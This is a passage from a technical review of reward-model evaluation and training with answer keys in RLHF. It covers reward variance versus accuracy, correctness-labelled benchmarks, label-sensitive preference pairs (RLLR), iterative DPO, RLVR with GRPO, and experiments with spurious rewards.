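$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

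Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, whereas variance depends on how far apart the scores are. If the scores are nearly equal, training does little to shift the policy towards either response. The researchers prove that, as the variance falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, whatever the reward model's accuracy.

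Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly 50% of the time, gives a plain wrong answer 45% of the time and a persuasive wrong answer 5% of the time. Two reward models score responses from 0 to 1:

| Response | Frequency | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| Plain wrong | 45% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Persuasive wrong | 5% | 0.50 | 1 |

Model A ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it uses most of its scale to mark down gibberish, which this policy never writes. Model B ranks the persuasive wrong answer too high, so it orders only 90% of right–wrong pairs correctly, but its reward variance is 0.17, compared with 0.000025 for model A.

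In the simplest kind of policy, each response $y$ has its own adjustable weight $\theta_y$, and a softmax turns the weights into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, training changes each weight at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. At the start, the share of correct answers rises about 78 times as fast with model B. It peaks at about 97%, and in the same time model A brings it to only about 60%. If training continues for long enough, model B's mistake takes over and the policy gives the persuasive wrong answer almost every time, while model A still leads slowly towards 100%. The better teacher therefore depends on when training stops.

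Razin and colleagues found the same pattern with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They treated scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground truth. They trained other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made one more by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, then put all the scores on a common scale.

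| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned proxy even worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated with variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the public dataset at −0.51. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed model, and the researchers note that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship. An average of variance and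 accuracy correlated best, at 0.94.

A reward model with high variance still needs to be accurate. When the researchers tested four public reward models on several policies, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. Longer training with a proxy also made the true reward level off sooner, and sometimes fall. The variance argument does not apply to best-of-n sampling, because picking the top response only requires ranking the responses correctly.

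The effect of a misranking also depends on which responses are misranked. In the worked example, model B's error does little harm for a long time because the policy rarely writes the persuasive wrong answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that errors on improbable responses have little effect over a limited training time. It also proves that some errors help. A policy can get stuck on a common, mediocre response, and scoring that response too low can help the policy reach a better one.

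They used this theory to adjust the accuracy measure so that a misranking does not count as an error when all the worse responses score below the policy's average reward. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

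### Benchmarks with correctness labels

Some newer benchmarks test reward models against checked answers instead of people's preferences. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which includes 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses, and the test's own answer key determines which are correct. All 32 come from a single model, so a reward model cannot score well by favouring whichever model writes better prose. The benchmark also leaves out most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were correct.

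The best reward model ranked the right answer higher in 69% of pairs. On programming problems, a reward model with 340 billion parameters did so in 49%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of up to 32 programs, many picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew.

Frick and colleagues tested which reward-model scores predict the result of training. They used nine reward models to choose training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained it on each set with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes from the public on the resulting models. Agreement with human preferences predicted the votes best, with an overall correlation of 0.77. Average accuracy on the correctness questions predicted them less well, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. The votes measure approval, so the study does not show which reward models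 make a policy more accurate.

Most prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. A small set has several valid answers. The researchers also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests, most of which have answer keys. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with its average result on these tests. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores pick better answers in mathematics and programming.

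Benchmark scores no longer reliably predicted policy quality when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. Reward models with very low scores did produce poor policies. Above that level, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as they shared the policy's starting model and were trained on similar prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they had started from a different model. Training a reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also hurt results. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

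### What to measure with an answer key

A developer with an answer key can test a reward model on the policy it will train. The developer can sample perhaps 32 responses to each problem from that policy, mark them with the key, and set aside problems on which all the responses are right or all are wrong. For each remaining problem, the developer can then compute the covariance between reward and correctness. This equals the policy's accuracy times its error rate times the gap between the average rewards of its right and wrong answers. The same product determines how fast the policy's accuracy changes as the KL penalty weakens. The covariance is large only if the scores both spread out and favour right answers, so it reflects both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores. In the worked example, it is 0.0025 for model A and 0.175 for model B. Reward models need a common scale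 before such a comparison, because doubling every score doubles the covariance.

The covariance describes the start of training and can hide rare errors, so the developer also needs to look at the highest-scoring responses. Plotting the accuracy of the top-scoring response against the number of candidates will show whether wrong answers score highest more often as candidates are added. A persuasive mistake that appears once in 1,000 responses will be in only about 3% of 32-response samples, but sampling 32 responses for each of 500 problems would still produce about 16 cases to inspect.

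The developer needs to repeat both measurements on copies of the policy saved during a short training run, because the mix of wrong answers shifts. With model B, the covariance turns negative once persuasive answers make up more than four-fifths of the wrong ones. The developer still has to track accuracy in the same run, because the correlations for PPO are too weak for any score computed beforehand to replace that check.

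## Building preference pairs from task labels

A reward model trained on people's choices can undervalue correct answers because few of the comparisons test correctness. When a task has an answer key, developers can keep the reward model and use the key to create the missing comparisons. A program pairs a response that has the correct label with one that has a wrong label, and always marks the correct one as preferred. Liao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this method at the Chinese technology company Tencent in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Label-Sensitive Reward for Natural Language Understanding*. They call it reinforcement learning with label-sensitive reward (RLLR).

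### From a news story to a training pair

The researchers first sampled responses from a fine-tuned model and counted how often two responses to the same question shared a label. More than 75% of the pairs did. These pairs, called rationale-sensitive, carried no information about correctness. They made up more than 90% of pairs on the film-review sets SST-2 and MR and on AGNews, a set of news stories sorted by topic.

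RLLR starts with supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 receives each training example with its correct label and writes a rationale for that label, and the language model learns to produce the rationale followed by the label.

GPT-4 then writes a rationale for a wrong label. One example in the paper is a Reuters story headlined "Wall St. Bears Claw Back Into the Black", about traders who bet on falling share prices. The correct label is "Business". The program picks "World Politics" at random from the three wrong labels and prompts GPT-4 to defend it "in a confident tone (regardless of the true answer)". The "Business" response wins the comparison automatically. GPT-4 sometimes refused to argue for a label, so the researchers trained a classifier to remove its refusals.

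Two of the eight tasks have numbers rather than categories as answers. In AppReviews, the answer is the number of stars a reviewer would give an app, and in STS-B, it is the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. For both tasks, the program adds between 2 and 4 points to the correct score, then subtracts 5 if the result is above the scale's maximum. For example, a correct score of 2.8 might become 6.1 after the addition and 1.1 after the subtraction.

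A reward model learns from 95,200 of these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. PPO then trains the fine-tuned model on 33,417 prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of the prompts' labels.

GPT-4 writes both responses under the same instructions, so the winner and loser should be similar in length and tone and differ mainly in correctness. But GPT-4 may write weaker arguments for labels it can identify as false, and a reward model could learn to detect weak arguments instead of wrong labels.

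### Small gains on eight tasks

Liao and colleagues compared RLLR with fine-tuning on labels alone, fine-tuning on labels with rationales, and RLHF. For the RLHF baseline, GPT-4 ranked five sampled responses to each question, which gave 119,975 pairs. GPT-4's instructions listed accuracy among the criteria but did not include the correct label. Since GPT-4 also wrote the rationales and judged their quality, the experiment compares labels with another model's preferences. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment still needs to be repeated with human annotators.

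The table gives each base model's average score, calculated from the published task results. Each average combines accuracy on seven tasks with the STS-B correlation coefficient multiplied by 100. MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, counts twice because it has two test sets.

| Base model | Labels only | Labels and rationales | RLHF | RLLR | Mixed RLLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
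| LLaMA2 7B | 86.03 | 86.83 | 86.88 | 87.56 | 87.51 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 85.33 | 85.81 | 85.95 | 86.33 | 86.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.00 | 87.57 | 87.54 | 88.56 | 88.37 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 85.84 | 86.56 | 86.61 | 87.19 | 87.25 |
| Bloom 7B | 82.80 | 84.19 | 84.28 | 85.09 | 84.79 |

Across the five models, RLLR scores 1.54 points higher than fine-tuning on labels alone and 0.69 points higher than RLHF. About half of the 1.54 points (0.79) comes from adding rationales to the fine-tuning data. Compared with fine-tuning on labels and rationales, RLHF adds only 0.06 points, while RLLR adds 0.75.

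The paper's column of averages differs from this table. Its figures for fine-tuning on labels alone match the task results, but the rest are 0.09 to 0.63 points too low. The column's averages would put RLLR only 1.28 points ahead of fine-tuning on labels alone. The headline gains of 1.54 and 0.69 match the task results, so the mistake does not affect the paper's main claim.

Sampling error is a more serious concern. The test set has 8,280 items, so the 95% margin of error on one model's average is about 0.7 points. Comparing two models on the same items can be more precise, depending on how often only one of them is right. The margin on the difference is about 0.5 points if that happens on 5% of items and about 0.7 if it happens on 10%. The gain over RLHF ranges from 0.38 points with ChatGLM3 to 1.02 with Mistral, so several of these results, taken alone, could be due to chance.

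The consistency of the results is better evidence that RLLR improves accuracy. RLLR beat RLHF in 39 of the 45 combinations of base model and test set, tied in five and lost in one. It also beat RLHF by about 0.3 points with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and about 0.8 points with a 3-billion-parameter Bloom. The 45 comparisons reuse the same test questions, so they are not independent. RLLR probably does improve accuracy, but the experiment gives a poor estimate of how much.

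### What the reward models learned

Liao and colleagues also tested the reward models on held-out label-sensitive pairs. On average, RLLR's reward models chose the correct response 90.4% of the time, compared with 79.2% for RLHF's. The next table shows the results averaged over the five base models, alongside the trained policies' gains.

| Task | RLHF reward model | RLLR reward model | RLLR policy's gain over RLHF |
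|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 88.4% | 90.8% | 0.50 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.2% | 93.4% | 0.41 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 88.2% | 95.1% | 0.34 |
| MNLI (inference) | 86.0% | 89.6% | 0.97 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 77.6% | 85.2% | 0.69 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 77.2% | 86.6% | 0.46 |
| AppReviews (star ratings) | 69.4% | 91.5% | 1.46 |
| STS-B (similarity scores) | 56.6% | 94.2% | 0.46 |

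RLHF's reward models did best on film reviews and news topics, where over 90% of the sampled pairs shared a label. With Mistral and Bloom on MR, and with Baichuan2 on SST-2, they even scored slightly higher than RLLR's. The researchers attribute RLHF's weaker results to the imbalance between the two kinds of pair, but if that were the main cause, its reward models should have done worst on these tasks. A small share of label-sensitive pairs may be enough when GPT-4 ranks them correctly and the label is easy to read from the text.

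RLHF's reward models were weakest on the two rating tasks, and on STS-B they did little better than chance. Yet correcting this weakness raised the policies' STS-B correlation by less than half a point. One likely reason is that every wrong score in an RLLR pair on STS-B is at least one point away from the correct score. A policy whose scores already correlate with the correct ones at about 0.92 makes mostly smaller errors, and these pairs don't train the reward model to distinguish between them.

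The held-out test also favours RLLR. RLLR's reward models were trained on label-sensitive pairs, while RLHF's were trained on responses sampled from the fine-tuned model. Some of the 11-point difference may therefore come from RLLR's training pairs being closer in style to the test responses.

### Label pairs or label information

RLLR differs from RLHF in several ways at once. It uses only label-sensitive pairs, picks the winner with the answer key instead of GPT-4's judgment, and uses responses written by GPT-4. RLHF's reward models also train for ten passes through the data, while RLLR's train for one. The number of pairs cannot explain the gain, because RLLR used fewer.

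Liao and colleagues do not report two runs that would have separated the main explanations. Having GPT-4 rank only label-sensitive pairs would have tested the effect of the mix of pairs. Using the answer key to pick the winner in RLHF's original label-sensitive pairs would have tested the effect of more reliable labels. They also do not report a run that drops the reward model and rewards the policy for matching the label.

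Somayajula and colleagues rewarded Llama 2 7B directly for correct labels, and it scored 96.4% on SST-2 and 88.8% and 88.2% on the two MNLI test sets. RLLR's LLaMA2 7B scored 96.8% on SST-2 and 85.1% and 85.9% on samples from MNLI. The comparison is loose because the direct-reward experiment trained separate weights for each task, while RLLR trained one model for all eight tasks on at most 5,000 labelled examples per task. Still, a policy can evidently reach this accuracy without learning from pairs, so RLLR's gain more likely comes from the information in the labels than from the pairing itself.

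The reward model is most useful when labels are scarce. A direct check can't score a response to an unlabelled prompt, but a reward model can, using what it learned from labelled prompts, though it will make some errors. Liao and colleagues treated the PPO prompts as unlabelled to imitate a developer with many texts and few annotations. Developers often build the reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, as in RLLR, so it may contain little information about the task that the policy lacks. This could be one reason for the modest gains.

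### Capping the reward for the label

RLLR ignores people's preferences about explanations, so Liao and colleagues built a mixed version with two reward models. One learns from label-sensitive pairs and the other from rationale-sensitive pairs. Their scores combine as

$$r_{\text{mixed}} = \min(r_{\text{label}},\, \lambda) + r_{\text{rationale}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Without the cap, the label score would dominate, because it settled at around 5 during training while the rationale score stayed within 1. The policy could then gain more by pushing the label score from 5 to 6 than by making the best possible improvement to its explanation.

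Suppose the cap $\lambda$ is 3. One correct response has a label score of 5 and a rationale score of 0.2, and another has 4.5 and 0.6. Without the cap, the first response has the higher total, 5.2 to 5.1. With the cap, both label scores count as 3, so the second has the higher total, 3.6 to 3.2. A wrong response with a label score of −2 still ranks below both, however good its explanation.

The cap works less well when the label reward model mistakenly scores a wrong response above 3. If the correct response also scores above 3, the label reward no longer separates the two, and the one with the better explanation is preferred. A single threshold for every prompt is also hard to justify, because scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

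The mixed version's average accuracy was 0.10 points below RLLR's, a difference too small to interpret, and 0.60 above RLHF's. GPT-4 also compared its responses with those of the model fine-tuned on rationales. It preferred the mixed version in 38% of cases and the fine-tuned model in 26%, and rated the rest as ties. Against the same fine-tuned model, RLHF won 39% of comparisons and lost 26%, while RLLR won and lost equally often, at about 30% each. When the mixed version was compared directly with RLHF, it won 34% and lost 33%.

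These preferences are weak evidence that the explanations are better, because GPT-4 had also ranked the responses used to train the rationale reward model, by the same criteria. The policy was therefore optimised for the preferences of the model that later judged it.

In one published example, the model must rate the similarity of two sentences, one about someone grating a carrot (misspelled as "greating") and the other about a woman grating an orange food. Both RLLR and the mixed version answer 1 out of 5, which looks much too low for two descriptions of nearly the same scene. The mixed version also adds a point about the "semantic field" and formats its argument in Markdown. These additions mainly make a doubtful answer look better supported, though Liao and colleagues present them as an improvement in the rationale.

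### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Developers can also use DPO to train the policy on label-sensitive pairs without a reward model. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, using Llama 2 70B Chat on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH). On GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and a program sorted them by whether the final answer matched the key. The researchers then formed ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. After training on these pairs, the model wrote new solutions and the process was repeated.

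In this method, the wrong responses are mistakes that the model actually makes, whereas RLLR's are arguments that GPT-4 writes on request. The training loss adds a second term to DPO's:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}\right)-\alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model from the previous round, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the correct and incorrect solutions, and $|y_w|$ is the length of the correct one. The second term rewards the policy for making the correct solution more likely, and the researchers set its weight $\alpha$ to 1.

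DPO alone does not guarantee that the correct solution becomes more likely, because its loss can fall while both solutions become less likely, as long as the incorrect one's probability falls more. In the GSM8K runs, standard DPO lowered the probability of correct solutions, while DPO with the added term raised it.

| Training method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
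| Imitating the correct samples | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Standard DPO on the pairs | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO with the added term, final round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

This experiment separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the pairing better than RLLR does. Imitation uses the answer key to select correct solutions and discards the rest. Pairing the correct solutions with incorrect ones raised accuracy by a further 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC-Challenge, but by only 0.9 on MATH. Pang and colleagues found that imitation also made incorrect solutions more likely, perhaps because right and wrong solutions share much of their text. Training against the incorrect solutions prevents this. But whether the pairs helped depended on the loss, and standard DPO did worse than imitation on both mathematics tests.

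The gains on GSM8K shrank over four rounds, from 17.5 points in the first to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 in the next three. Fresh samples still helped, as two ordinary rounds reached 78.0%, compared with 74.8% for a single round with twice as many pairs. On ARC-Challenge, the model made fewer mistakes in later rounds, which reduced the number of pairs from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third.

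The 26-point rise on GSM8K can't be fairly compared with RLLR's gain of 0.69. Liao and colleagues started each reinforcement learning run from a model already fine-tuned on their task, whereas Pang and colleagues started from a chat model that had not been trained on GSM8K. Pang and colleagues also had no RLHF baseline.

### Fresh pairs and the likelihood term

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often developers need to renew the pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems with DPO, pairing a random correct response with a random incorrect one. The model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with pairs made before training. It reached 58.9% when the current policy supplied new responses every 100 steps, and 58.7% when it did so at every step.

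GRPO, which rewards correct answers directly, reached 58.1%. With standard errors of 1.2 to 1.3 points, this is statistically indistinguishable from DPO with fresh pairs. Both methods used the same answer key, so converting correctness labels into pairs had no noticeable effect. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one also made no substantial difference.

The added likelihood term brought no benefit in these runs. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the probability of the correct responses did not fall much even without it. The term seems to address a particular failure of DPO, in which that probability falls, and developers can check whether they need it by tracking the probability during training.

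They also left out multiple-choice problems, because a model can pick the right option without useful reasoning. Pang and colleagues had the same concern about ARC-Challenge, where a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but accuracy still rose.

### Choosing which responses to pair

RLLR picks the wrong label at random, so a business story is as likely to be paired with "Sports" as with "Science and Technology". A reward model may learn little from "Sports", which is easier to rule out. *AudioLens* (2026), which trains a model to sort speech recordings into groups, uses the correct grouping as the preferred answer and a wrong grouping sampled from the model as the rejected one. It favours wrong groupings that are close to the correct one or contain common errors, such as merging two groups. *MDPO* (2025) narrows the contrast further in mathematics by also pairing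 correct and incorrect versions of a single reasoning step.

The source of the winning response also matters. *InfiAlign* (2025) pairs verified solutions from stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, with the trained model's own wrong answers. Because the two responses differ in source as well as correctness, DPO can lower its loss partly by copying the stronger model's style.

Sampling until a correct solution appears avoids that problem but brings in more accidental successes. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the check accepts a wrong solution with probability $\epsilon$. Among accepted solutions, the share that are wrong is

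$$\frac{(1-p)\,\epsilon}{p+(1-p)\,\epsilon}.$$

If a checker accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, about 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong when the model solves the problem half the time, but 49% are wrong when it solves it one time in 20. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts re-examined accepted solutions. They judged 28% to be wrong on problems that needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 35% on problems that needed three or four, and 49% on problems that needed five to eight.

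Their alternative takes only two samples. If both are wrong, the model is given one failed attempt and the correct answer, and writes a corrected solution. The program then removes the final answer and checks whether the model can recover it from the reasoning alone, to catch explanations invented to fit a known result. The corrected solution then becomes the preferred response, paired with the failed attempt. RLLR's rationales, which GPT-4 also writes to fit a given label, go through no such recovery check.

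With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this method averaged 22.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 20.7% for ordinary pairs drawn from 16 samples, which took five times as long to prepare. But ordinary pairs drawn from two samples averaged 21.7%, and each figure has a reported uncertainty of 0.5 points, so the results are stronger evidence against heavy sampling than for the correction step.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, questioned whether models learn correctness from these pairs. They sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter one with DPO. Separate runs used pairs with a correct winner and an incorrect loser, two correct solutions, two incorrect solutions, or an incorrect winner and a correct loser. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between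 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but accuracy rose even when that preference was reversed.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, and they cite earlier findings that DPO often works mainly by pushing the policy away from the losing response. Every losing response here came from a smaller model, so moving away from that model's habits might help whether or not the response had the right answer. The starting model was also already strong in mathematics, so the labels had less to add. The experiment suggests that developers building pairs from labels could run an easy control by training a second copy of the model on the same pairs with the winners and losers swapped. They would then credit the labels only with the difference in accuracy between the two copies.

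## Rewarding correct answers directly

Label-sensitive pairs bring the answer key into training indirectly, through a comparison between two responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the comparison. A program checks each response against the key, and the result is the reward.

### A check in place of a reward model

In each round of training on the film review, the policy writes several responses. A program extracts the final label from each one and compares it with the answer key. A response that ends in "positive" earns a fixed reward, and any other response earns nothing. An algorithm such as PPO then adjusts the policy's weights to make the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated policy writes the next batch.

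Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave the method its name, although others had already used answer checks to train models in mathematics. They define the reward as

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and put it in the RLHF objective in place of the reward model's score. The KL penalty stays, so the closed-form optimum still applies. As long as the reference model sometimes answers correctly, accuracy rises towards 100% as $\beta$ shrinks, whereas the flawed reward model in the earlier three-response example drove it down to 18%.

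Every correct response gets the same multiplier, so a correct label is rewarded as much with a careless rationale as with a good one. This fits the earlier result by Wen and colleagues, in which training on correctness made answers more accurate but hardly more convincing. If the reference model is never right, the policy never receives a reward to learn from.

### Learning from a group of responses

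PPO needs a second network, the value model, which predicts how much reward a response will earn. Responses that beat the prediction become more likely. GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value model and compares responses to the same prompt with one another. If $G$ responses earn rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

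Suppose two of eight responses are correct and earn 1 point each. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

When all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group. This happens in 10% of groups when the model solves the problem 25% of the time, but in 66% when it solves the problem 5% or 95% of the time. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems of medium difficulty.

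GRPO also keeps PPO's clip. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the response was written. The algorithm maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

usually with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Once the probability of a rewarded token has risen by a fifth, raising it further brings no benefit until the policy writes new responses.

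### When exact match is too strict

Uniform groups are a serious problem when correct answers are rare. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each training question required it to link two to four facts. The researchers compared three rewards:

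- Exact match gives 1 point if the answer has the same words as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie", exact match gives 0 and F1 gives 0.8.
- F1 with a format minimum also gives 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference.

Three models were trained with each reward and tested on seven benchmarks. Before training, the model matched the reference exactly on 9.2% of questions, averaged across the benchmarks. Training on exact match raised this score the least, to 27.1%, compared with 30.5% for F1 and 30.7% for the format minimum.

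Early in training, about 5% of responses exactly matched the correct answer. At that rate, at least 77% of groups of five contain no match and so give GRPO no learning signal. Partial credit can still separate a near miss from a completely wrong answer. Jayadas and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, because they did not record how much rewards varied within groups. They did find that models trained on exact match failed to finish 22.8% of their responses to multi-step questions, compared with 12.7% for models trained on F1 and 5.0% for those trained with the format minimum. Exact match gives a nearly right answer no more reward than an unfinished one, which weakens the incentive to finish.

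The experiment used one small model, and the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks they reported. Exact match may also start slowly. The figures above cover the first 180 steps. In the one set of runs that continued to about step 310, exact match reached 31.8%, slightly ahead of the format minimum at 30.9% but behind F1 at 35.2%. A study of larger models, which Jayadas and colleagues cite, found the opposite ranking because its F1-trained policy stopped giving final answers.

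Other researchers give partial credit where requiring an exact match would be too strict. Somayajula and colleagues set the reward for STS-B similarity scores at 2.5 minus the distance from the correct score. However, partial credit brings back some objective mismatch. In one set of runs by Jayadas and colleagues, the format minimum produced the highest training reward but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, because it rewarded well-formed wrong answers.

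### Tülu 3's recipe and results

Lambert and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and finally RLVR. The RLVR stage used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 problems from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH, and 14,973 requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length. A correct response earned 10 points, and a response that hit the length limit before ending lost 10.

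They trained with PPO and started its value model from a general reward model, which worked better than starting it from the policy. Preference data thus helped predict the reward without determining it. Adding the reward model's scores to the reward from the correctness check made the results noisier.

The table shows each model before and after this stage. IFEval tests constraints like those in the training prompts. The average also covers knowledge, reasoning, programming and chat, and uses a slightly different set of tests for the largest model.

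| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Average | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

Scores on the targeted benchmarks rose in eight of nine cases, mostly by a point or two. The 8B model's gains are slightly overstated because the researchers selected its checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores.

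The largest gain is the 405B model's 7.4 points on MATH, but nearly half of it recovers a loss from preference training. DPO had lowered the model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9 while raising its win rate on the model-judged AlpacaEval 2 from 30.4% to 49.8%. RLVR then raised MATH to 67.3 without lowering the win rate.

Training can still over-optimise when the check is accurate, because the check covers only the tasks in training. Some runs with 8B models reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from the reference model, and its average score across all tests usually fell. They conclude that RLVR can improve the targeted skills but does not guarantee a higher overall average.

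### How much the labels explain

Developers can also use an answer key without reinforcement learning, by training a model to imitate the correct labels. Somayajula and colleagues compared the two approaches using Llama 2 7B on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes SST-2 and MNLI. Their PPO reward was 1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. They also included BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, for comparison.

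| Method | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, instructions only | 46.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, with one to five examples in the prompt | 58.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, supervised training on the labels | 78.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, PPO on the labels | 84.8 |
| BERT-base, supervised training on the labels | 79.6 |

Supervised training achieved 32.4 of the 38.7 points that PPO gained over instructions alone. The remaining 6.3 points may overstate the contribution of reinforcement learning, because the supervised baseline is suspiciously weak. It scored 73.8% on SST-2, below the same model without any training (75.7%) and far below BERT-base (93.5%). SST-2 alone accounts for 2.5 of the 6.3 points.

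The other tests show a similar pattern. PPO beat supervised Llama 2 by an average of 10.0 points on the five test sets where supervised Llama 2 did worse than BERT-base, but by only 1.8 points on the four where it did better. This may be because the supervised method trained the model to predict the whole sequence of instructions, input and label. If every token counted equally, the label made up very little of the loss.

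When Liao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on labels alone, it averaged 86.0 on an overlapping set of tasks, and their full method added 1.5 points. An advantage of one or two points over competent supervised training is therefore more plausible than one of 6.3 points on tasks like these.

The size of the gain also depends on the starting model. On STS-B, PPO raised Llama 2 7B's score by 65.1 points, from 27.5 to 92.6, but raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's by only 8.5, from 83.7 to 92.2.

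Reinforcement learning has more to do in mathematics, because the answer key contains final answers but no working, and the policy has to discover reasoning that leads to each answer. If scores then rise, it is natural to attribute the improvement to the answer key.

### Improvement under random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on that inference. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba that started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and changed only the reward.

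| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the model had often given | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

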